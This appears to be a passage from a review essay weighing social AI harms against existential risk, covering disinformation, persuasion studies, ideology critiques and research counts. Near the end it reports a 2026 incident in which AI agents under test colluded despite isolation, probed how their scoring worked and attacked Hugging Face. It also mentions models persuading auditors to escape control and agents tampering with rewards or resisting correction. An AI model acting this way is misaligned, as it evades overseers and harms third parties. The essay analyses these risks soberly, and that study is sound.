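The best-documented overlap is in technical tools. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what individual neurons and circuits in a model compute. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for detecting bias as well as for safety. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives interpretability as its example of a method that moved from social risks to existential ones. But Kasirzadeh adds that researchers still have to identify what else they would need to make methods designed for social harms work for catastrophes.

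Audits, incident reporting and legal liability differ in how well they transfer from social harms to catastrophic risks. Audits transfer poorly, because auditors have records of past loans but none of past AI takeovers. Liability works when a victim can sue and the company can pay, but a catastrophe could leave no one alive to sue or cause more damage than the company could pay for. Incident reporting probably transfers best, because a regulator could use one database for discriminatory hiring tools and for agents that escaped their test environment, though the two kinds of report would need different specialists to read them.

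### Decisive and accumulative risk

The idea of a causal chain comes mainly from Kasirzadeh. She calls the conventional picture of existential risk decisive, meaning that the catastrophe comes as one abrupt, large-scale event. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips kills people so that they cannot switch it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips. The philosopher Toby Ord makes suddenness part of the definition, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

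Accumulative risk, by contrast, builds up through many smaller disruptions. Each one leaves society a little less able to recover from the next, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated documents look like real ones, and people who expect to be watched have stopped speaking freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

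The scenario supports a broad definition less than it appears to. Its trigger is a cyberattack, and Kasirzadeh counts engineered pathogens among the social risks that lead up to it. Most of the company frameworks that Silva criticised as too narrow already cover cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. The more ordinary social harms, such as unemployment, distrust and surveillance, matter to the argument only if they determine whether society recovers from the blackout. That is plausible, because a government in an emergency needs people to believe its instructions, but Kasirzadeh assumes this rather than showing it.

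To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the same connections let countries share vaccines and restart trade. She acknowledges that the idea needs testing with computer simulations. She also says there is no inherent reason to find accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, though someone who thinks both very unlikely could agree with that.

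### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without society breaking down. David Krueger, a co-author, accused his fellow existential-risk researchers of stretching the term "AI safety", so the idea that ordinary social change could end in catastrophe has support on both sides of the dispute.

According to this argument, people influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their participation to function. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and reasonably content, even if its elections are rigged. That reason would weaken if AI systems did most of the work, including producing culture and running the government. The changes would also reinforce one another.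 Companies that profited from automation could spend the money on influencing politics and culture, and so weaken laws that might have slowed them down. People could end up permanently powerless even if no AI system rebelled.

This is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but it is one in Critch's sense only if the powerless people would eventually die out, which would need a further argument.

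Kasirzadeh also fears a different failure from Kulveit and colleagues. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions become too weak to cope, so strengthening them would help. For Kulveit and colleagues, an efficient administration that no longer needs its citizens is part of the danger. Their argument gives people worried about existential risk a strong reason to study job loss and concentrated power, but much less reason to study a biased lending model.

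### From unfair loans to civil war

Bohdal and colleagues do connect biased models with the collapse of society. They begin with existing cases, including an investigation which found that mortgage-approval systems in the United States were 40 to 80% more likely to deny applicants of colour than white applicants. The rest of the argument is a sequence of predictions:

1. A biased model makes biased decisions, and those decisions become training data for the next model. If a court's software recommends longer sentences for one group, its members find it harder to rebuild their lives after prison and may reoffend more, which makes the next version harsher.
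2. Biases in different areas add up. Worse health care leads to worse schooling, and worse schooling to worse jobs.
3. The group protests, but institutions have come to depend on the software and can't easily remove it.
4. Some protesters turn to violence, especially if drought or high food prices have already made life harder.
5. Unrest becomes civil war, and civil wars in many countries at once endanger civilisation.

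Bohdal and colleagues model bias as growing like compound interest, at an amplification rate they call β. If β is 1, the bias stays the same from one generation of models to the next, and if β is more than 1, it grows. With a hypothetical β of 1.1, the bias would be about 2.6 times as large after ten generations. They cite research showing that models can amplify the bias in their data, but they don't estimate β for any deployed system over several generations.

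Compound growth also cannot continue for long in this setting. If a bank refused 20% of a group's applicants and that rate grew by 10% with each new model, the refusal rate would pass 100% after 17 rounds, which is impossible. Long before then, a regulator, a lawsuit or a competitor looking for good customers would probably have interrupted that growth.

The last steps have the least support. Bohdal and colleagues' main precedent is Syria, where a drought is thought to have contributed to the uprising of 2011 and the civil war that followed. The war was a disaster for Syrians, but it did not threaten human civilisation, and drought was one of several causes. Bohdal and colleagues themselves say that unfair AI would be only one of several sources of tension. Their paper gives good reasons to monitor how bias changes when developers retrain models on the results of earlier decisions, but only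 weak reasons to think that fairer mortgages would noticeably reduce existential risk.

### People who fight back

Societies sometimes stop harms from accumulating, through strikes, elections and new laws. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, people slide towards disaster without much opposition. Jedlička says these scenarios contain only feedback in which each change makes the next one worse. For example, in Kasirzadeh's scenario, governments respond to protests against surveillance with more surveillance, though voters might also replace the government.

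His examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who contested the use of AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party might restrict AI to keep control. The same permanent disempowerment is therefore less likely to occur everywhere than a single global account suggests.

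Jedlička slightly overstates his complaint against Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries on the way to collapse and says that accumulated damage reduces society's ability to correct itself. Jedlička's history is also less reassuring than it might seem, because he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could add that strikes work because employers need the strikers, and that AI might remove that need. Screenwriters can still bargain because studios still want their scripts, but if the disempowerment argument is right, resistance has to succeed while people are still needed.

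Resistance does not always make the world safer, either. Jedlička thinks people's expectations of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Such an upheaval might stop AI development, but he says a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. He also accepts events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique is a good reason to distrust any single story about the future, but he does not estimate how much resistance would lower the risk.

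### How a chain changes the odds

Invented numbers show what a causal chain would have to include. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4% if institutions are weak and 1% if they are healthy. Without disinformation, there is a 30% chance that institutions will be weak, so the total risk is

0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 1% = 1.9%.

If disinformation raises the chance of weak institutions to 50%, the total risk is

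0.50 × 4% + 0.50 × 1% = 2.5%.

Disinformation has added 0.6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which is the 20-point rise in the chance of weak institutions multiplied by the 3-point difference that weak institutions make. If either number were zero, disinformation would not add to the risk. Anyone making this argument must therefore show both that disinformation damages democracy and that a damaged democracy handles dangerous AI worse.

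The table keeps the rise from 30% to 50% and varies what institutions do.

| Invented case | Chance of catastrophe if institutions are weak | Chance if they are healthy | Total risk without disinformation | Total risk with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy institutions prevent many catastrophes | 4% | 1% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Institutions make no difference | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Healthy institutions help, but catastrophe is very unlikely | 0.004% | 0.001% | 0.0019% | 0.0025% |
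| Effective states build dangerous systems sooner | 1% | 2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

In the last case, disinformation reduces the risk, because a badly governed country is also bad at building powerful AI. Weak institutions could therefore lower the risk as well as raise it. The case in which catastrophe is very unlikely shows that a causal link between social harms and catastrophe cannot settle the older dispute about how likely catastrophe is. Quinn, the official who put the chance of extinction at 0.001%, could accept that weak institutions quadruple that chance and still see little reason to spend money on preventing extinction.

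Whether fighting disinformation is a good way to prevent catastrophe also depends on the size of the link. Suppose technical research could cut the risk by a tenth, whether institutions are weak or strong. If the risk is 2.5%, the research would remove 0.25 percentage points, and undoing the effect of disinformation would remove 0.6. But if disinformation had raised the chance of weak institutions only from 30% to 31%, undoing it would remove 0.03 points, while the research would remove about 0.19.

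### AI fakes in the elections of 2024

The 2024 elections let researchers observe the effect of disinformation directly. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, described deepfakes of politicians as an "atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. It also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, including those in the UK and France.

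Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the predicted effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They had expected this in 2023, when they and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier were already sceptical about generative AI and misinformation. Part of their explanation is how people consume information and decide whom to trust. To sway voters, a fake video has to reach them, compete with everything else they see and come from a source they believe, and AI only makes the video cheaper to produce. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders of Harvard concluded that the feared "death of truth" had not arrived, according to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* on Schneier on Security.

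This is strong evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but it does not show that disinformation is harmless. An election result is only a rough measure of how healthy institutions are. A fake that changes nobody's vote might still make people doubt genuine recordings, and fewer citizens might believe a fairly elected government in an emergency. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that 2024 brought no widespread catastrophe but warn against mistaking this for stability.

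Simon and Altay raise the possibility that alarm about AI and elections itself reduces people's trust in democracy. If so, exaggerating the danger of disinformation to protect institutions might weaken them.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

Chatbot conversations can influence people much more than fake videos seem to have. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find and create election information. In experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and Costello and other colleagues (2026) used them to talk people into believing some.

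The most demanding test compares AI with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared each effect with that of a friendly, non-political chat with an AI.

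The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. Coaching on how the AI had won did not close the gap. AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers whose firm had worked for the charity for years.

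AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accuracy made little difference. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims, which is worrying if we rely on voters to reject falsehoods themselves. However, some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

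The effects faded, however. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants about the policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders, or any effect of AI or the human persuaders on donations.

The effect on public opinion depends heavily on how many voters take part. If a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have one such conversation, and the effects were the same outside the experiment, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points several months later. Most voters will not spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot without being paid, as the study's participants were. But people who use a chatbot every day might have hundreds of political conversations with it, and Hackenburg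 and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

These experiments make it harder to dismiss AI persuasion on the basis of what happened in 2024. But they do not establish the causal chain, because changing someone's opinion about a policy does not necessarily weaken a court or a parliament. Rival campaigns might cancel each other out, and accurate information might leave voters better informed. None of the studies measures whether people would stop trusting a government in an emergency, or how much that would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the difference between 4% and 1% in the example remains a guess.

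The experiments better support two other connections. The first is that if a few AI models are the best persuaders, the companies that control them can decide which causes the models argue for, even if every campaign has equal access and the models never make false claims. This fits the disempowerment argument more closely than the disinformation argument. The second is that the same capability could cause both a social harm and a catastrophe, whether or not democracy weakens first. A model that can persuade voters might also persuade the people who are supposed to audit it, and a model with goals of its own could use this ability to escape their control.

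### What a proven link would justify

Even a small or uncertain link is a good reason for joint study, because estimating how disinformation affects the risk of catastrophe requires both people who understand institutions and people who understand AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute supported the persuasion experiments, for example, and their results matter both to election officials and to people worried about losing control of AI.

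This is not enough to justify a joint institution, and Kasirzadeh herself proposes separate arrangements for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risks, she wants central oversight of advanced AI, comparable to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers that spread between banks. A banking regulator could then deal with unfair loans and warn others if the same fault appeared in hospitals and courts.

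A single institution for both problems could also raise the risk of catastrophe it was meant to reduce. In the invented example, suppose that a joint agency undid the entire effect of disinformation, bringing the chance of weak institutions back down to 30%. Suppose also that this work made the agency so unpopular that it lost experts on dangerous AI, and the chance of catastrophe rose from 4% to 5% under weak institutions and from 1% to 1.5% under healthy ones. The total risk would be 2.55%, slightly higher than before the agency began. If the backlash were small enough, the agency would lower the total risk.

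The case for using a single word for both social and existential risks is even weaker. Kasirzadeh calls strictly separating the two epistemically unsound, and if one leads to the other, it is a mistake to study them as though they were unrelated. But people need different names for them in order to say that one causes the other, just as a doctor needs different words for smoking and lung cancer to warn a patient that smoking causes lung cancer.

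Calling social harms "AI safety" because they lead to catastrophe could also exclude some of them. Job loss and concentrated power might qualify, but a biased lending model might not, since it is doubtful that unfair mortgage decisions would lead to catastrophe. When a bank refuses a family a mortgage because of their race, it does them an injustice whether or not a catastrophe follows. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition avoids this problem because it counts the refusal as a harm in its own right.

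## Histories and interview studies that call existential-risk advocacy an ideology

Some critics call existential-risk advocacy an ideology, a more basic objection than complaints about its vocabulary or its neglect of problems such as unfair mortgages. "Ideology" has several meanings, and critics often give evidence for one but draw a conclusion that depends on another.

Suppose a farmers' union warns that a river will flood within ten years and asks the government to raise the banks. An opponent who calls this ideology might mean that the warning is false, or that it serves the farmers' interests because taxpayers would pay for the banks. The opponent might also mean that it contains disputed values, because the union counts lost crops as damage but ignores the wetland that the banks would dry out. The warning could serve the farmers' interests and still be correct. Rainfall records would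 help to show whether it is false, and the union's accounts would help to show who gains, but neither would settle how much the wetland is worth.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The most ambitious historical critique comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they say their 2024 paper explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI.

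The acronym TESCREAL covers seven movements, including transhumanism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, try to reason better, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, and a summary by the human rights consultant Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, present an argument with roughly five steps:

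1. Engineers can test a system with a specific task, such as reading X-rays, against what the task requires. Nobody has defined AGI well enough to test it this way, so its popularity as a goal needs explaining.
2. The explanation lies in seven overlapping movements that promise a technological utopia.
3. These movements descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. A second wave hoped to improve people through new technology, and Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL movements in it.
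4. Racism, classism, ableism and other prejudices of the early eugenicists survive in the movement to build AGI.
5. That movement therefore produces systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while the language of safety helps its members to avoid accountability.

The argument is mostly about values, and its last step is about interests. None of its steps is a claim that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. People who fear extinction could accept the point about testing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, wants an international "off switch" for superintelligence because it thinks nobody is close to making such a system safe.

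The historical evidence is strongest for transhumanism. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, dates the word to 1957. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised it, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Torres (2023), in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, adds a 1996 email in which Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom apologised for the claim in 2023.

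The email matters because Bostrom did much to introduce the concept of existential risk, but it is evidence about only one man in his twenties. To show that the same prejudice is common among people who build AGI, Gebru and Torres would need evidence about those people, such as a survey of their opinions or a study of whom they hire.

The larger difficulty is that where a belief came from does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation. An auditor who uses correlation to show that a lending model disfavours Black applicants is not continuing Galton's programme, and Galton's views do not make the finding any less true.

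The origins of a belief matter more when little else supports it. Some arguments about superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale, much as IQ tests do, and a reader who distrusts that scale has good reason to ask for a better argument. But the warning about extinction depends only on the assumption that machines could become much better than people at things like planning, hacking and persuasion, which doesn't require ranking human groups. The warning also has origins outside eugenics. Tech Policy Press quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more efficient.

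### Members who want opposite things

The essayist Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym can help a confused outsider. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem rather similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

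These shared assumptions are a poor guide to what people want done about AI, though. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That is close to Yudkowsky's policy, even though the two have very different hopes for the distant future. Andreessen's hopes are similar to Yudkowsky's, but he wants the opposite policy. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether AI would kill us, which can't be settled by studying the history of their shared ideals.

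Brennan also complains that Torres treats TESCREAL as a single creed whose members believe all of it. The complaint fits Torres's journalism better than the 2024 paper. According to Globaia's digest, the paper is about the ideologies that drive the race to AGI, and it concedes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies. This answers the objection that members disagree, but it also makes the thesis harder to test. If engineers can build AGI without having heard of cosmism, salaries and competition between companies might explain the race without reference to eugenics.

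Brennan is less clear about what divides Torres from the longtermists. Brennan first attributes the disagreement to "factual matters", such as whether AI might kill everyone within 30 years, but later says it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. Each explanation is probably half right, because the facts determine how likely a given future is, but people need values to decide whether it would be a disaster.

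### The values inside "existential risk"

Existential risk includes extinction, but also the loss of humanity's "potential", or what Brennan calls a "greatly curtailed future". Calling a future curtailed requires some idea of how it should have gone.

Critics are right that the concept of existential catastrophe contains disputed values. Bostrom's own list of such catastrophes includes a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. If people lived in peace and good health for the next million years but never left Earth or built minds more capable than their own, many would consider this a triumph. A transhumanist might consider it the permanent loss of nearly everything humanity could have become, and no experiment could show which view is right.

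The weight longtermists give to future people is another such value. Torres objects that, for a longtermist, the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be that trillions of future people were never born, rather than that 8 billion people died. The usual reply is that people can want to prevent those 8 billion deaths without being longtermists.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose a $1 billion research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only people alive today, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each, far less than rich countries will pay to prevent a road death. If the programme lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it prevents 8 expected deaths at $125 million each, and a government that counted only living people would reject it. A longtermist who also counted 8 trillion future people would get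 a cost of about $125,000 per life and approve it.

So counting future people changes the decision only when the programme's effect is very small. Brennan says people who worry about AI generally expect advanced systems well before 2100, and that hardly any of them defend their work as a one-in-a-billion gamble. If so, Torres's objection to longtermism does not affect most of their case. Someone could still dispute their estimates, but that would be an argument about facts.

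The reply applies only to extinction. Anyone who also wants to prevent a peaceful million years on Earth, because it would waste humanity's potential, has to directly defend the value they place on that potential.

### Whose catastrophe counts

Silva asks which people stand for "humanity" in warnings about existential risk. Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who says that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as the human being in general and defines Black people in opposition to him. If Wynter is right, a list of threats to humanity may in practice be a list of threats to white bourgeois men.

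Silva's examples include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing us as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. But extinction would also kill every Black person, so Hinton can rank it above discrimination without valuing anyone's life less.

Wynter's argument is stronger against the concept of existential risk itself. Slavery and colonialism destroyed whole societies, but humanity survived and kept most of its potential, so by the usual definition neither was an existential catastrophe. Advocates can fairly reply that they never meant the term to cover every terrible thing, as long as they do not also treat "existential" as the test of what deserves attention.

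Silva goes further and says that AI safety neglects racial harm because the field has intellectual roots in eugenics. Some of the evidence is that most company safety frameworks leave out racial discrimination. The few exceptions show that this omission is a choice. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it, and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use.

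The omissions do not show why most companies chose differently. If they left out discrimination because its victims are Black, one would expect them to include harms that fall mainly on affluent white professionals. But a framework built around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control also has no trigger for a model that puts thousands of accountants out of work. Giving priority to preventing sudden, physical disasters would explain both omissions. That priority is also a value judgement that companies should have to defend, but people can hold it without inheriting anything from eugenics.

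### How a community comes to agree

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies the epistemic culture of existential-risk advocates, meaning the habits by which they produce knowledge and decide what to trust. It traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It then examines four ways the combined community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (including careers advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

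These could reinforce one another. For example, a student might read on a forum that AI could end humanity, consult a careers adviser who reads the same forum, and then enter an essay competition whose judges work for organisations the adviser recommends. All of them might be honest and careful, but the student has met the same premise three times and may mistake this for three independent reasons to believe it.

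Money could strengthen the effect. Silva, summarizing this research, says overlapping funding networks help hold the community together, so the student's first salary might come from the donor who paid for the prize. The field probably depends less on a single donor now, because *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

The community also developed largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this let researchers avoid academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. A reviewer who thinks the whole premise is silly can be frustrating, but might also notice an assumption that everyone on the forum shares.

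A talk abstract from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed and her colleagues worked, describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". This is ideology in the sense of disputed values, but it does not make the claims false. Epidemiologists are often right about epidemics, though they also share journals, funders and a moral conviction that they should prevent deaths.

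Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth but did not give the parallel communities that work on present-day harms the same scrutiny. Their study therefore cannot show that existential-risk advocates are unusually closed. AI ethics has its own conferences, funders and moral commitments, and comparing the two communities would require studying both by the same method. A description of how beliefs spread also cannot show how many members would have reached the same conclusions on their own.

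### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare existential-risk advocates with their rivals, but they use only one text for each of three groups. MIRI's *The Problem* represents existential-risk advocates, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and the *Research Philosophy* of Gebru's institute, DAIR, represents critical scholars of AI. They read each text for its vision of the future, its view of the present social order, its attitude to science and technology, and how much control it leaves to people.

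MIRI expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments coordinate to stop it. Andreessen believes that technology and free markets can solve every material problem if regulators stay out of the way. DAIR wants communities to take part in research from the beginning, to be paid for it, and to be able to refuse harmful technology altogether. If disputed values are enough to make a text ideological, then all three texts are ideological, including the one by the critics at DAIR.

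Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. But if people can change the future by adopting a remedy, it isn't fixed. MIRI's call for an off switch, for example, would make no sense if its staff thought that nobody could change the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev also set out to investigate how the groups make AI's future seem inevitable, which assumes that the groups do this.

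The study uses one text per group, so it cannot show what most members of any group believe. The texts also differ in kind, since DAIR's is mainly about how to conduct research and MIRI's is a warning. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that their study is only a snapshot and that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose a middle position that they call pragmatic governance. Regulators would record the harms that AI systems actually cause, try out rules on a small scale and revise them as results came in. They would treat catastrophic scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. The proposal is modelled on nuclear regulation, which improved after accidents such as Three Mile Island. MIRI's obvious objection is that nobody could revise the rules after losing control of a superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that most AI failures so far have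 been gradual and observable, but they concede that the nuclear comparison may not hold. That depends on whether smaller failures would give enough warning of a large one.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that alarm about AI serves the interests of the companies that build it. They describe public fear of AI as an unusual kind of moral panic, a sociologist's term for outrage that far exceeds the real harm. In a classic moral panic, newspapers and politicians turn on a marginal group, such as a youth subculture. In this one, Luccioni and LaCroix say, the main people spreading alarm are the AI companies' own executives, chief scientists and investors. They argue that warning that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power and draws attention away from harms the companies are causing now.

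The critics are right that a frightening product can attract investors, but it is much less clear that executives are the main source of the warnings. The marketing explanation fits an executive who warns of extinction while asking for money to build faster, but not a campaigner who wants development to stop. Yudkowsky was warning of extinction long before today's AI companies existed, and a company that makes its money from large models would lose most of it if governments followed MIRI's advice.

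Calling the alarm a "moral panic" also assumes that the danger is small. If AI might kill everyone, public alarm would not exceed the harm, even if some people profited from it. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore need a separate argument that the extinction warnings misrepresent the danger.

### "Lacks empirical warrant"

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, breaks the usual argument for existential risk into steps: a machine improves its own design, the improvements speed up until it far exceeds human intelligence, and its goals lead it to destroy us. He argues that none of this had happened by November 2025, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea, and that the existential-risk thesis therefore "lacks empirical warrant". He also argues that the thesis serves an interest by distracting people from a few companies' control of computing power.

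His best evidence is about self-improvement. He says that experiments meant to produce it brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers came up with every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. This was a reasonable objection to anyone who claimed in 2025 that a runaway process had already begun.

Two of El Louadi's graphs are much weaker. One shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but its line plots predicted rather than measured performance. He calculated the predictions from the growth in computing power using a scaling law, a formula in which performance improves smoothly as computing power grows. The line would therefore look smooth whether or not AI systems had begun to improve themselves.

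The other graph shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. No model can score more than 100%, so annual gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however much the models improve.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical that one is near. That is correct, but how much more sceptical depends on when we should have expected to see signs of one. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 10% chance that AI would become catastrophically dangerous. If there was only a 20% chance that clear signs would appear by 2025 even if the danger was real, their absence should lower that estimate to about 8%. If there was an 80% chance, it should fall to about 2%. Most of the sixty years are weak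 evidence, because on any theory the computers of 1975 could not have redesigned themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

El Louadi listed "autonomous strategic awareness" among the things nobody had observed. Eight months later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

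The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, as it later described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This sequence is hard to explain as marketing, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had identified the attackers.

The incident counters part of El Louadi's charge. Agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, worked together despite measures meant to keep them apart, and broke into a real company's systems. It also fits the pattern Bostrom's paperclip story was meant to illustrate, in which a machine uses harmful means to pursue a harmless aim. El Louadi had cited chatbots' flattery of their users as a sign that AI is too deferential to be dangerous, but a system that tries to please whoever marks its work may also try to find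 out how the marking is done.

The agents were in a test that called for hacking, which makes it less surprising that they hacked something. The incident does not show that they wanted to hurt anyone, that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, or that machines were redesigning themselves to become more intelligent.

Extinction would require several further steps, and people can learn a great deal about one step while still disagreeing about the others. Take two people who both thought, before July, that there was a 10% chance of AI agents seriously escaping human control. The first thinks that, if they did, there would be a 5% chance that people could never regain control, and then a 20% chance that everyone would die. Her estimate of extinction is

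10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%.

The other person puts the later steps at 0.1% and 1%, so his estimate is 0.0001%. If the attack persuades both of them to raise the chance of escape to 40%, her estimate becomes 0.4% and his becomes 0.0004%. Both now consider extinction four times as likely as before, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 1,000.

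## What counts of papers, citations and benchmarks show

Critics of a broad definition fear that it groups unlike problems together, while its defenders complain that researchers treat related problems separately. Both claims are partly about how researchers behave, so people can check them against data on what researchers publish, whom they publish with and what their safety tests measure.

### A broad field with little about fairness

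In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research to find out whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, then added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

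They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that performs badly because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The second largest was about lack of monitoring, which includes work on explaining what a model is doing. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained papers on agents that tamper with their own reward signals or resist correction, and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give no exact share for present or future systems because they did not sort papers that way, but the largest groups deal with faults that existing systems already have.

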